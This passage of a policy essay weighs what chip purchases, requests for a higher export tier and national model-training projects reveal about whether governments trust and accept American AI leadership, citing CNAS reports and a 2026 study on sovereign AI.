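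These purchases mostly show dependence. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any government outside China building a computing project in the near term without American technology. In the earlier illustration, a country keeps buying as long as the American offer is worth more than the alternative, however unfair it thinks the conditions are. When the alternative is a sold-out Huawei chip, buying an Nvidia chip is almost no evidence of what a country thinks of American leadership.

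Requests for promotion to a higher tier are better evidence of acceptance, at least in Poland's case, because Polish officials minded their country's rank much more than a quota it was unlikely to reach for some time. The Swiss government hired lobbyists when it faced both quotas and tariffs, which looks more like ordinary self-interest.

Governments have more choice over models than over chips, so their decisions about models are more revealing. All the models that countries have trained from scratch are far behind the best, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Their sponsors accepted worse performance in return for control. Some wanted a model that handled their own language well, and some wanted to protect confidential data, but a government that fully trusted its foreign suppliers would have had less reason to make that trade.

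Governments seem less confident that American terms will last. I find much less evidence that they have stopped thinking the United States is entitled to lead, and some may never have thought so. India and the UAE have been looking for a position between complete independence and dependence on the United States or China. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) argues from their experience that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on either power.

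Washington now runs a programme to promote complete packages of American AI abroad. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) suggests that the programme's success may depend on how well it meets the demand for sovereignty. By August CNAS had concluded that even America's closest allies would not accept dependence on the full American package. It advised Washington to make access more predictable and to help partners build their own capacity with American technology.
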